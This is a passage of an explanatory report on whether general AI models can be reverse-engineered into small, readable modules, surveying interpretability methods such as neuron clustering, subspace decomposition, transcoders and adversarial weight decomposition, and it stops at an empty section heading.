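# Reverse-engineering general AI models into specialised modules, and whether the modules are cheaper and more reliable

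## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A general AI model is a single model, trained on broad data, that people use for many kinds of task. It uses the same large set of numbers to translate a letter as to find a bug in a program, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. So nobody can point to the part that does the translating, or test it separately. One proposed remedy is to reverse-engineer the model. Researchers, with other AI systems doing most of the work, would take it apart, work out what the pieces do, and rebuild its separate skills as small modules that people can read, test and run separately.

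Supporters hope such modules would cost less to run than the general model and fail less often. Nobody has yet rebuilt a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) in this way. Existing results cover small networks and single behaviours inside larger ones. Several older proposals differ on whether taking models apart is the right place to start.

The part of the plan that involves taking a model apart belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the approach as bottom-up, meaning that researchers examine neurons, layers and connections to try to recover the exact computation that turns an input into an output. Neel Nanda, a researcher in the field, compared it on the podcast AXRP (2023) to recovering a program's source code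 from the compiled binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs but that people can hardly follow. The analogy makes the task look a little easier than it is, because a person wrote the program's source code in named parts, while a neural network never had source code. Training adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs are good, and nothing in that process requires the result to divide into parts that a person would recognise.

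### How a transformer computes

Most general language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model, and each layer adds something to each vector. After the last layer, one more multiplication converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

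A network's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes for each input. The weights are like the code of an ordinary program, and the activations are like the values of its variables while the code runs.

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of the query with the key at that position and at every earlier one (a single number, large when the two vectors point the same way). It then divides these numbers by a scaling constant and converts them into positive weights that add up to one. The head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. In "Mary gave John the book because she", a head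 at the word "she" might give most of the weight to "Mary" and so carry information about Mary forward.

The layer's other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It computes

MLP(x) = W_out · f(W_in · x)

where x is the vector at that position, W_in and W_out are matrices of weights, and f is a simple function that leaves positive numbers roughly as they are and pushes negative ones to zero or close to it. Each entry of f(W_in · x) is a neuron. One row of W_in determines which inputs activate the neuron, and one column of W_out determines what an active neuron adds to the vector.

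Heads and MLPs in every layer read from the same running vector and add their results back to it. Each component's input is therefore the whole vector, including what every earlier component has added. A function in ordinary software declares its arguments, so a programmer knows what can affect it, but a transformer component has no such list. Anyone who wants to extract a component must first find out which of the earlier contributions it depends on.

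### Why its parts are hard to read

Interpretability researchers describe the inside of a network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or containing an open quotation, that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. Many neurons help represent more than one feature, which makes circuits harder to read than if each neuron stood for a single feature. A network can store more features than a layer has neurons by sharing neurons among them, which researchers call superposition.

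A small example shows why sharing a neuron is useful. Suppose a network has one spare neuron for two features, "the text is French" and "the text is computer code". Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the neuron stores the difference, h = French − code. Later components recover French as max(0, h) and code as max(0, −h).

| Input | Neuron h | French, as read out | Code, as read out |
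|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Code only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| French and code together | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The scheme fails only on the last row. If each feature turns up independently in one input out of a hundred, both turn up together in one out of ten thousand. Reserving the neuron for French would instead produce an error on every piece of code, which is one input in a hundred. Training lowers the total error, so it favours sharing. (The example simplifies. Neurons in real transformers seldom go far below zero, and a real network spreads each feature over many neurons at once.)

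Sharing neurons between functions makes a network harder to split into modules. A researcher who tests the neuron only on French and English prose will label it a French detector and miss its response to code. Switching the neuron off (ablating it) to remove the network's French will also damage the network's handling of code. If modules were made by dividing up the neurons, each would contain parts of the others' functions.

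Reading is possible in at least some networks all the same. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda described a small network that learned modular arithmetic, the addition of numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. By studying the weights he found that the network treats each number as an angle and combines two angles through the trigonometric identity

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

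Nobody had programmed this algorithm into the network. Nanda tested the account by ablation. Removing the parts the algorithm depends on ruined the network's performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. This is strong evidence for this one network, but the network had a single, exactly specified task with a known mathematical structure, and few of the tasks people give a general model are like that.

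### What counts as a module

In this report, a module is a part that does one recognisable job, has a defined input and output, and can be tested or run separately from the rest. A component is any smaller piece that some method divides a network into, such as a neuron, an attention head or a fragment of a weight matrix. Every module contains components, but most components don't meet the definition of a module. The shared neuron in the table above, for example, has an input and an output but no single job.

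Much of the appeal of modules is that each could be tested separately. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2024), two founders of the London start-up Conjecture, retell an anonymous former Oracle employee's account of working on a database program. He says that nobody understands its millions of lines of code as a whole, so every change sends programmers through millions of tests and thousands of failures. Leahy and Alfour think neural networks are even harder to test, because Oracle's programmers can at least test one small part of the code in isolation, and nobody can do that for a network without knowing where its parts are. The story is second-hand, and it also gives a reason to doubt the proposal, since programmers can read Oracle's code line by line and still don't understand the program as a whole.

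Discussions of modular AI often conflate three properties. A system is readable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output, specialised if it handles one domain or one task, and small if it needs few parameters and little computation. Each property can occur without the others, though people tend to picture a module with all three.

Being specialised, being small and being readable are separate properties. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that a translation service has a tightly bounded task, text in and text out, but would still gain from deep knowledge of history, philosophy or chemistry. It can therefore be specialised without being small or readable. A compact language model trained on general web text is small, but it produces text on any subject and nobody can read how it works. A well-documented operating system can be read file by file, but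 it is enormous and does hundreds of jobs. The arithmetic network was already small and specialised before Nanda analysed it. The analysis made it readable, but no smaller, faster or more accurate.

Smallness, readability and specialisation support different claims about a module, and a result that establishes one of these properties is little evidence for the others. A small module costs less to run, even if its developer doesn't understand how it works. People can inspect a module only if it is readable. Thorough testing depends mostly on specialisation, since a tester can cover a narrow range of inputs far better than a wide one.

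### A scheme for rebuilding a model

The short forum post *Reverse-engineering using interpretability* (Beth Barnes, 29 December 2021) gives an early description of the whole procedure. Barnes was writing up ideas from a reading group on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Her aim was safety, not cheaper modules. She wanted a model that people could be confident they had explained correctly, and proposed to get one by building a second model to fit the explanation.

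The work starts with an ordinary large model that is trained on whatever data is available and is not trusted. Automated interpretability tools describe what each component does, in plain language where possible. People then check the descriptions for anything they don't want the model to do, and change the plan accordingly. They might remove a part that reasons about its human supervisors, or correct a rule that looks likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs.

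In the rebuilding step, developers train a small model for each description to imitate a person carrying out the function described. Barnes's example is image recognition. For a component low in the network, people label patches of an image according to whether they contain an edge, and a small model learns to do the same. For a higher component, people see only the outputs of the lower components, such as the positions of windows, wheels and a car body, and say where a car is likely to be. Another small model learns to imitate them. To save human labour, developers could train one larger imitator on many pairs of a description and a person's work from it, then use it in place of people for the remaining components.

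The last step is to distil the whole assembly of small models, which means training one network to imitate its outputs. The resulting network should cost about as much to run as the original did. Developers also keep the assembly and can run it on any example to check the distilled network's answer.

Barnes's scheme changes how an auditor's errors show up. If an auditor misreads an ordinary model, the auditor has a false belief about it, but the model behaves as before. In the scheme, a misreading produces a replacement that does the wrong job, so the new model performs worse and somebody can notice. Barnes says this assumes that a network trained on human labels will reproduce the human function on further inputs of the same kind. Distillation then relies on the same assumption again.

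The end result fits poorly with the hope for small, cheap modules. People can inspect the separate parts only in the assembly, which is bulky and slow, while the system that gets used is again a single network with no visible divisions. Barnes expected this network to cost as much to run as the original model.

She lists many difficulties, most of which apply to any later attempt. One is choosing the level of detail at which to describe the model. A description as fine as "this part computes the AND of these two inputs" is easy to get exactly right, and the rebuilt model will perform well, but thousands of such statements don't help anyone judge whether the system as a whole seeks power. Broader descriptions of larger parts would help with that, but they are much harder to make exact, so the rebuilt model performs worse. Past some size, a person may be unable to carry out a part's function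 at all, which leaves nothing to imitate.

Another difficulty is that replacing each part of a big network with a small network multiplies the number of parameters. Barnes gives what she calls a somewhat silly example, in which a full image-and-text model replaces each neuron in an early layer and a language model the size of GPT-3 replaces each neuron after that. She calls the result extraordinarily inefficient, and the only remedy she offers is distillation.

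The most fundamental objection is that a powerful model may represent the world in terms that have no human equivalent. People could then copy its low-level operations without understanding what they are for, and so reproduce the black box piece by piece. The same problem arises when people try to make a model report truthfully what it has learned, and Barnes offers no solution. She adds that the scheme might require more from interpretability than ordinary auditing does, because an auditor can look for one particular danger, while a builder needs to understand essentially everything the model does.

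Barnes suggests some compromises. Developers could leave a component unchanged if they cannot explain it but think it harmless. They could replace only the parts they understand, retrain the rest around the replacements, and repeat. Or they could let a small unexplained network supply extra input to each readable part, with a training penalty that limits how much it contributes. Each compromise recovers some performance by letting some opacity back in, and developers can say how much. A reader commented under the post that some components might not need a replacement network if an algorithm could find an equation that does the same job. This idea is close to later work on extracting programs from networks.

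She reported no results. The first experiment she wanted was modest. It would replace the output of a curve-detecting neuron in a well-understood vision model with a number that a person picks after looking at the image, and measure how much accuracy falls over around a hundred images.

Others doubted that the approach would get far. Steiner (2022), in *Take 1*, argued that any safety plan that relies on turning networks into fine-grained pseudocode should have very modest goals. Nanda, who went on to run the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had by 2025 given up his earlier hope of complete reverse engineering and saw the field as one useful tool among several. Both views leave room for taking apart some of a model, which might be enough to supply useful modules.

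### Starting from parts that people understand

Developers could also build a capable system from parts they understood from the start. Conjecture is a useful example because it once had its own interpretability team, which discussed its work with researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. In February 2023 the company changed its main direction to cognitive emulation, which meant building systems that solve problems by the steps a person would take. A chess program, for instance, would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. A part may still contain a neural network, provided the designers know where the unexplained computation is and can keep it from affecting the rest of the system.

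Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) turns this into four prohibitions for designers: no ever-larger models, no autonomous agents, no big black boxes, and no systems that learn an entire course of action through training alone. The company proposes to "build the most specific modules or models that can solve a given task" in place of black boxes, with a person supervising a larger system that assembles them. Conjecture accepted that the result would be less powerful than a superintelligent model and considered this an advantage.

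Sceptical readers of the February announcement replied that dividing a system into parts does not by itself make it understandable or robust, and that someone has to demonstrate those qualities for each design. Another reader, a club-level chess player, said that most of his skill was an intuition about good moves that he could not put into words. This is a central problem for the plan, because a program that follows people's stated reasoning will not reproduce skills they cannot explain, and a learned, unreadable part has to supply them.

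By December 2024 the plan had become a five-phase roadmap, from software tools and a new programming language to full cognitive emulation. Leahy and Alfour's model for adding new tasks is Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs, storing them, and calling them in later programs. People can read each program. But Leahy and Alfour also report that the library deteriorated, from sensible entries such as one for crafting a chest to a second version of a routine for mining exactly five pieces of coal. This suggests that even readable modules can accumulate into a library that nobody would want to maintain.

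In the roadmap's fourth phase, on teaching a model new knowledge in a controlled way, Leahy and Alfour write that developers who start from a pretrained model cannot know everything already in it, "and reverse engineering seems hopeless". They give no argument for this. They propose instead an "empty" language model, which would first learn patterns of language and reasoning without facts, and then take in facts one at a time while its developers watch what it infers from each. Conjecture found this too expensive to build and turned to fine-tuning, the further training of existing models. It therefore ended up working with pretrained models, whose contents, by its own account, it cannot fully know. This suggests that building an empty model is too expensive for a small company, though it does not show that reverse engineering would succeed.

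### Bounded services and extracted code

K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, arrived at a modular picture of AI by considering what AI systems are for. He treats general intelligence as something a collection of services can have. Each service has a limited task, limited resources and an end point, and one of the services is developing new ones. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), state that automated service development already is general intelligence. Designers don't need to understand a service's inner workings, because they can control it by restricting what information it receives and passes on. Drexler also holds that structure comes from composing components rather than partitioning a unitary system, a view at odds with disassembling general models. He had expected specialised systems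 to supply specialised services, but acknowledged after the arrival of GPT-4 that one general technology was supplying translation, coding and medical answers. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt a broad model to a narrow role.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, propose to let neural networks do the learning, then use AI to extract what a network has learned as ordinary code, and run that code only when it comes with a formal proof that it meets requirements set by people. Finding such a proof may take a very capable AI, but a simple program can check it, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it. The extracted code would not have to be easy to read, as long as a proof checker could handle it. The plan requires that the network's skill can be expressed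 as code and that somebody can write down precisely what the code must do. Both conditions are met for adding numbers on a clock, but it is hard to say what the requirement would even look like for summarising a court ruling.

These proposals leave two questions that only evidence can settle. The first is whether anyone can find parts of a trained model that each do one job, describe them correctly, and replace or remove them without losing the abilities that made the model useful. The second is whether the resulting modules are worth having. Even a perfect module has to be compared with a call to the general model, and with a small specialist model trained in the ordinary way, without anyone understanding how it works. The comparison has to include the cost of extracting the module, the cost of deciding which module should handle each request, and the requests that no module covers.

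## Finding groups of neurons that share a function

If a general model already contained a separate part for each skill, taking it apart would mostly mean finding those parts. Earlier studies found neurons that respond to particular languages or tasks, and in some cases disrupting them badly damaged the corresponding ability. But the sets of neurons for different skills overlapped a good deal, so nobody could extract one set without taking part of another. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for sets that do not overlap.

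### Sorting neurons by what activates them

They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of open language models from Alibaba. Of their 8,400 text samples, 1,200 from each of seven categories such as coding, mathematics, translation and writing, they used 7,000 to look for groups. They recorded how strongly every MLP neuron in every layer activated on each sample, averaged over the sample's tokens, which gave a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each sample. To keep neurons with large activations from dominating, they rescaled each row by subtracting the neuron's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

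The algorithm sorts the rows and the columns together. It divides the neurons into K groups and the samples into K groups, and pairs each group of neurons with one group of samples. The seven category labels play no part in the sorting. The algorithm looks for the division with the highest score, where

score = (average activation inside the K matched blocks) × (balance of the block sizes)

A block is the part of the table that covers a group of neurons and that group's own samples. Its size is the number of neurons times the number of samples. The balance term is the harmonic mean of the K block sizes, which drops sharply if any block is tiny. For example, two blocks of size 100 have a harmonic mean of 100, while blocks of size 199 and 1 have a harmonic mean of about 2. Without this term, the highest-scoring grouping can be one huge group and a few tiny ones.

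The search starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the group that raises the score most, does the same for the samples, and stops when a full round moves no neuron or sample. The resulting division is good but not necessarily the best possible.

The researchers set K by hand and tried 5, 10, 15 and 20. They can't use the score to choose K, because more groups mean smaller blocks, which lower the balance term in any model. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the balance term fell about sixteenfold between K = 5 and K = 20. Blocks of equal size would give almost exactly that drop, since each block at K = 20 would have a quarter as many neurons and a quarter as many samples as at K = 5. The groups therefore come out similar in size because the objective rewards it, whether or not mathematics and translation use similar numbers of neurons.

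To name the groups, Yu and colleagues gave another language model the samples that activated each group most and asked it what those samples had in common. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with K = 10, one group was named Algorithmic Programming. At K = 20, several narrower groups replaced it, including Code Analysis & Debugging and Software & System Programming. Groups for creative, formal and professional writing likewise replaced the single Writing group. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions inside the model. The finer names make sense, but the algorithm takes K as given and would return twenty groups from any network, so K doesn't show how many skills the model has. Some groups also seem to reflect the form of a text more than any skill. In one example with K = 5, one group was for short direct queries and another for prompts in languages other than English.

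The paper's evidence that the groups are real includes a heatmap in which each group of neurons responds strongly to its own samples and weakly to the rest. This mostly confirms that the optimisation worked, because the algorithm had maximised exactly this quantity. In a more independent test, a simple linear classifier had to name the category of each held-out sample from only the average activation of each group. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it was right 74% of the time with ten groups and 81% with twenty, compared with 14% for guessing. Groups from K-means, a standard clustering method, did only a little worse, at 69% and 79%. A group's activity clearly carries information about the kind of task, but this test doesn't show that the group performs the task.

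Yu and colleagues did not ablate their groups or run any group on its own. Running one on its own would be difficult, because the groups contain only MLP neurons and no attention heads, and each group spans many layers. For instance, the neuron count of the mathematics and physics group peaks at layers 15 and 32, and its neurons in layer 32 also receive input from components outside the group. By this report's definition, these are groups of components, not modules.

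The lack of overlap is also built into the method, which requires every neuron to belong to exactly one group. Yu and colleagues call this a simplification that identifies each neuron's primary function. The rescaling then makes shared neurons hard to notice. If a neuron averages 10.0 on mathematics and 10.1 on writing, only the difference of 0.1 can affect its grouping after rescaling, and the calculation ignores its large contribution to both.

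### Dividing the activations instead

Neurons may be the wrong units to group, since superposition spreads a feature over many of them. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide up the activations instead. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vector that runs through the layers has 1,536 entries. Splitting the space of these vectors into subspaces, which are sets of directions within it, turns each activation into several smaller vectors that add up to the original.

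They start from the idea that many features exclude one another. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob, so a network can represent both names in the same few dimensions with little interference. But the subject's name and the topic of the text regularly occur together, so the network does better to represent them in separate dimensions. Each set of alternatives would then have its own subspace, much like a variable in a program, which holds one value at a time.

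To find such subspaces, the method rotates the whole space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It then adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. Activations lie close together along a few lines when a block holds one variable, but spread out when it mixes parts of two, because all the combinations of their values turn up. The method begins with many small blocks and merges any two that still share a lot of information. The number of subspaces therefore depends on the data, but also on the merging threshold and initial block size, which the researchers set.

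In a toy network that compressed two groups of twenty features into twelve dimensions, the method recovered both groups almost perfectly. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, separate subspaces held the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic.

The experiment on larger models used prompts that contradict facts the models learned in training. A typical prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and ends with the unfinished sentence "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". A model can answer "Physics" based on its training or copy "Literature" from the prompt, and Qwen2.5-1.5B copied about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn made two altered versions of each prompt. One replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented name, about which the model had learned nothing. The other replaced only the first mention, so that the statement about literature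 no longer concerned Planck. While the model processed the original prompt, they replaced the values in a single subspace with those from an altered prompt, a technique known as patching.

One subspace of 256 dimensions appeared to carry the memory. Patching it from the version with two invented names made the model copy "Literature" every time, while patching it from the other version did not change the rate of remembered answers. Another subspace of only 64 dimensions mattered for copying from the prompt and had little effect on memory. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, had a similar separation. Huang and Hahn caution that nobody knows the full circuits behind either answer.

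This is better evidence than the clustering offers, because the researchers intervened and the answers changed. But the first subspace carries remembered facts about whatever name the model is reading, and presumably any task that needs such a fact can use it, so the researchers did not separate two skills. A subspace also can't be run alone, because it only holds values, while the weights that write to it and read from it do the computing. Huang and Hahn hope to trace which components write to and read from each subspace. Other researchers divide the weights themselves, for example into rank-one pieces (each the product of one column and one row of numbers).

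### Machinery that many skills share

Anyone who wants to separate a model's skills needs to know how much of the information inside it passes through shared channels. Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each token in the vocabulary, they computed the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Around 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes exchange information through one shared space.

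The clearest sign of sharing comes from an experiment with prompts about the capital of France, the language most people there speak and the continent it is on. In each prompt, the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent. The same edit would probably not have changed both the geography and language answers if the model represented the country separately for each. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, edits of this kind produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model processes small numbers differently, or the method misses the directions that represent them.

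The weights show the same pattern. MLP layers in the middle of the network amplify the workspace directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small set of attention heads copies them from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. Switching off the most specialised 1% of heads in those layers cut correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce them.

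They also removed the ten most active workspace directions at every position and ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through fourteen tasks. The model did almost as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a passage. It went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong on questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, under the strongest ablation. On translation, summarising, analogies and sonnets, it did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Most people would list these as separate skills, but they all depend on the workspace. They may depend on different directions within it, since the ten most active ones change from position to position. A researcher who tested only translation could have mistaken the workspace for a translation module.

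Some processing happens outside the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So the model may have separable parts, at least for routine work, but Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the workspace divides into clearly encapsulated modules.

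Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that the workspace consists of directions across neurons that also carry other content, rather than neurons of its own. An algorithm that assigns each neuron to a single group therefore can't represent the workspace as a group. The commentary also includes Nanda's replication of some of the original paper's findings on an open-weight model, which is useful because outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights.

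### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for a skill if the skill fails without it. It is sufficient if it can perform the skill with everything else switched off. A module has to be sufficient because it is meant to run apart from the rest. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat necessity and sufficiency as separate causal notions and urge care in drawing conclusions from finding information inside a network.

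A group of neurons can be active during a task without being necessary for it. In the experiment with Spanish passages, the word "Spanish" was about equally present in the workspace during four kinds of task, but replacing it changed the answers in only two. Similarly, a group of neurons that is active on mathematics might only detect that the text contains digits. Ablation is a better test, but people often read too much into its results too.

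Suppose a small network can add and multiply. A group of 800 neurons, the reader, turns the words "three" and "four" into the numbers x = 3 and y = 4. An adder of 100 neurons computes x + y, and a multiplier of 100 neurons computes x · y. A part that is switched off outputs zero.

| Parts left on | "Add three and four" | "Multiply three and four" |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 7 | 12 |
| Reader and multiplier | 0 (wrong) | 12 |
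| Adder and multiplier | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| Adder alone | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| Reader and adder | 7 | 0 (wrong) |

Switching off the adder gives as clean a result as a researcher could hope for, because addition fails and multiplication is untouched. It is tempting to call the adder the network's addition module. But the adder alone returns 0, since without the reader both its inputs are zero. It is necessary for addition and nowhere near sufficient. (Ablation can mislead in the other direction too. If the network had a spare reader, switching one off would change nothing, and a researcher might dismiss it as useless.)

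A clustering algorithm would have trouble here because it must assign the reader to one group, even though the reader is equally active on both kinds of request. If it groups the reader with the adder, removing the "addition group" also breaks multiplication, and the "multiplication group" can't work by itself.

The example also shows how shared neurons can make separate modules more expensive. A working addition module needs the reader and the adder, which together have 900 of the network's 1,000 neurons, so two independent modules need 1,800. If the reader had 100 neurons and the other two parts had 450 each, one module would need 550 and two would need 1,100. How small a module can be therefore depends heavily on how many neurons its skill shares with others, and none of these studies measures that for a whole skill.

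The direct way to test whether part of a model is sufficient for a function is to keep that part and switch off everything else. The algorithm Nanda found in a modular-arithmetic network passed this test, since removing everything else slightly improved the results. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Huang and Hahn tried it. Pruning comes closer, because it deletes part of a model and checks what the rest can do, but deleting components at random has sometimes worked as well as deleting components that look irrelevant.

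Developers could avoid the duplication by keeping one reader and letting both modules call it, the way ordinary programs share a library. This is easy in the toy network, because the reader passes on only two numbers, and anyone can test the adder by supplying them directly. It would be harder in a transformer, where an adder would not have such a short list of inputs.

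## Splitting a model's weights into small components

Neurons and attention heads often serve several functions at once, so researchers look for units with a single function in a model's activations or its weights. Work on activations started earlier and has been applied to much larger models, but work on weights is more directly relevant to building modules, since a module would have to be made of weights.

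### Splitting the activations

A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train on the activations at one point in a model. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_F d_F

The directions d are fixed, while the coefficients a vary with the input. Training makes the sum match x while keeping nearly all the coefficients at zero. There can be many times more directions than entries in x, so features that share neurons can each have their own direction. Researchers call each learned direction a latent, and many latents respond to something people can name. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Their survey also lists failures, including latents that never activate, duplicates, and latents that differ when training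 starts from another random seed.

An autoencoder describes what information is present at one point in a model, but not how the model produced it. A transcoder imitates a piece of the computation. It learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again with only a few latents active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can contribute to the outputs of several layers. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, where the nodes are the active latents and each edge estimates how strongly one latent raised or lowered another.

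The model itself still doesn't compute with these parts. *Paper Summary*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that autoencoders decode the inputs and outputs of computations, not the model itself. A transcoder is a new network with its own weights and usually a much wider layer, so it can produce the right outputs by a different method. A developer who finds an interesting latent still doesn't know which of the original weights to change. Nobody can compute the model's output from an attribution graph alone either, because the graph records how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt, but not the function that connects them.

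A transcoder with a larger dictionary, meaning more latents, tends to replace one broad latent with several narrow ones, a problem known as feature splitting. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents trained on the same model. In the smaller one, 57% of the latents had more than one close match in the larger one. In the extreme case, a transcoder could give every training example its own latent, which would reproduce the data perfectly without explaining anything.

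### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore divide up the weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each piece is a column u times a row v. When the matrix receives an activation vector x, the piece reads from it by computing the number v · x, then writes that multiple of u to the output. Δ is what the pieces leave over, and training keeps it very small. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate functions that are in superposition. Any selection of these pieces is a set of weights that the original architecture could run, which is not true of a transcoder.

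There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum. VPD looks for one in which each input depends on only a few pieces, and the rest make no difference. A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show what this means. With a semicolon between rows, let

W = [3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The first piece, P, is the column (2, 2) times the row (1, 1), and the second, Q, is the column (1, −1) times the row (1, −1).

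| Input | P contributes | Q contributes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |

For the input (1, 1), P produces the whole output. Q acts on the difference 1 − 1 = 0 and adds nothing, so switching it off or halving it leaves the output at (4, 4). For (1, −1), Q produces the whole output, and for (1, 0), the output depends on both. Both pieces contribute to every entry of W (the 3 in the top left corner is 2 + 1), so deleting individual weights cannot remove Q.

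### Testing pieces by switching them off

In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which pieces an input depends on, so VPD trains a second network, the causal-importance function, to predict which ones matter. For every piece and every position in a text, it outputs a number g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the piece has to stay on, and 0 means the model can do without it.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition made each piece as large as the entire model, which took too much memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition switched to rank-one pieces and tested them with random ablations, mostly on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) identified a weakness in that method, which scored each word of a text separately. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", a piece would get the same importance at both occurrences of "bank", although the second probably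 matters more to the output. VPD scores importance with a transformer that reads the activations entering every decomposed matrix, at all positions together.

During training, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always has a mask of 1 and stays fully on. A piece with g = 0 can have any mask, so it may be on, off or partly on. If the importance values are right, the model's output should hardly change, whichever values of r the method picks.

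A test has to switch off the unimportant pieces in different combinations, not just all together. Suppose we add two pieces to the small matrix above, R = [5 0; 0 0] and −R. They cancel, so the sum is still W. On the input (1, 1), R adds (5, 0) to the output and −R subtracts it again. Switching both off changes nothing, so they would pass as harmless in a test that did only this. But switching off −R alone changes the output from (4, 4) to (9, 4). With independent random masks on the two pieces, the average error is about 1.7, and the worst choice of masks gives an error of 5.

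VPD therefore draws some values of r at random and finds others by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts them to make the output worse. This search is the adversary in the method's name. If either R or −R were marked unimportant, the search would find values of r that damage the output, so the causal-importance function has to mark both as important. Other parts of the training objective penalise important pieces, which favours removing R and −R.

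The same test discourages feature splitting. If the method replaced one general piece with a hundred narrow copies, each for a different set of inputs, the adversary could switch on many copies at once and make the output far too large. In four runs with between half and four times the usual number of available pieces, the decomposition always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them.

### The five loss terms

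VPD trains the pieces and the causal-importance function together on a weighted sum of five terms. The two reconstruction terms measure changes in the output using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more.

| Term | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | Changes in the output under the worst masks found |
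| Random reconstruction | 0.5 | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | 0.0002 | Pieces with importance above zero |
| Frequency minimality | 0.0001 | Pieces that are important at many positions |
| Remainder size | 10,000,000 | Weights left over in Δ |

(The weights differ so much partly because the terms have very different natural sizes.)

The reconstruction terms are meant to keep the pieces faithful to the model. Random masks also stop training from stalling early, and from improving the worst case at the expense of the average one. Without the importance term, the method could mark every piece as important, fix every mask at 1 and reproduce the model without explaining anything. The remainder term makes sure that the pieces, rather than Δ, contain the model's computations.

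Frequency minimality favours splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs. Suppose the piece does each job at a different 100 positions out of 1,000. The importance term gives no reason to split it, because one piece that matters at 200 positions gets the same penalty as two that matter at 100 each. The frequency term multiplies each count by log₂(1 + count), so the combined piece gets a penalty of 200 × 7.65 = 1,530, while two separate pieces get 200 × 6.66 = 1,332 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error, and say they have no general measure of how simple a piece is.

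### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

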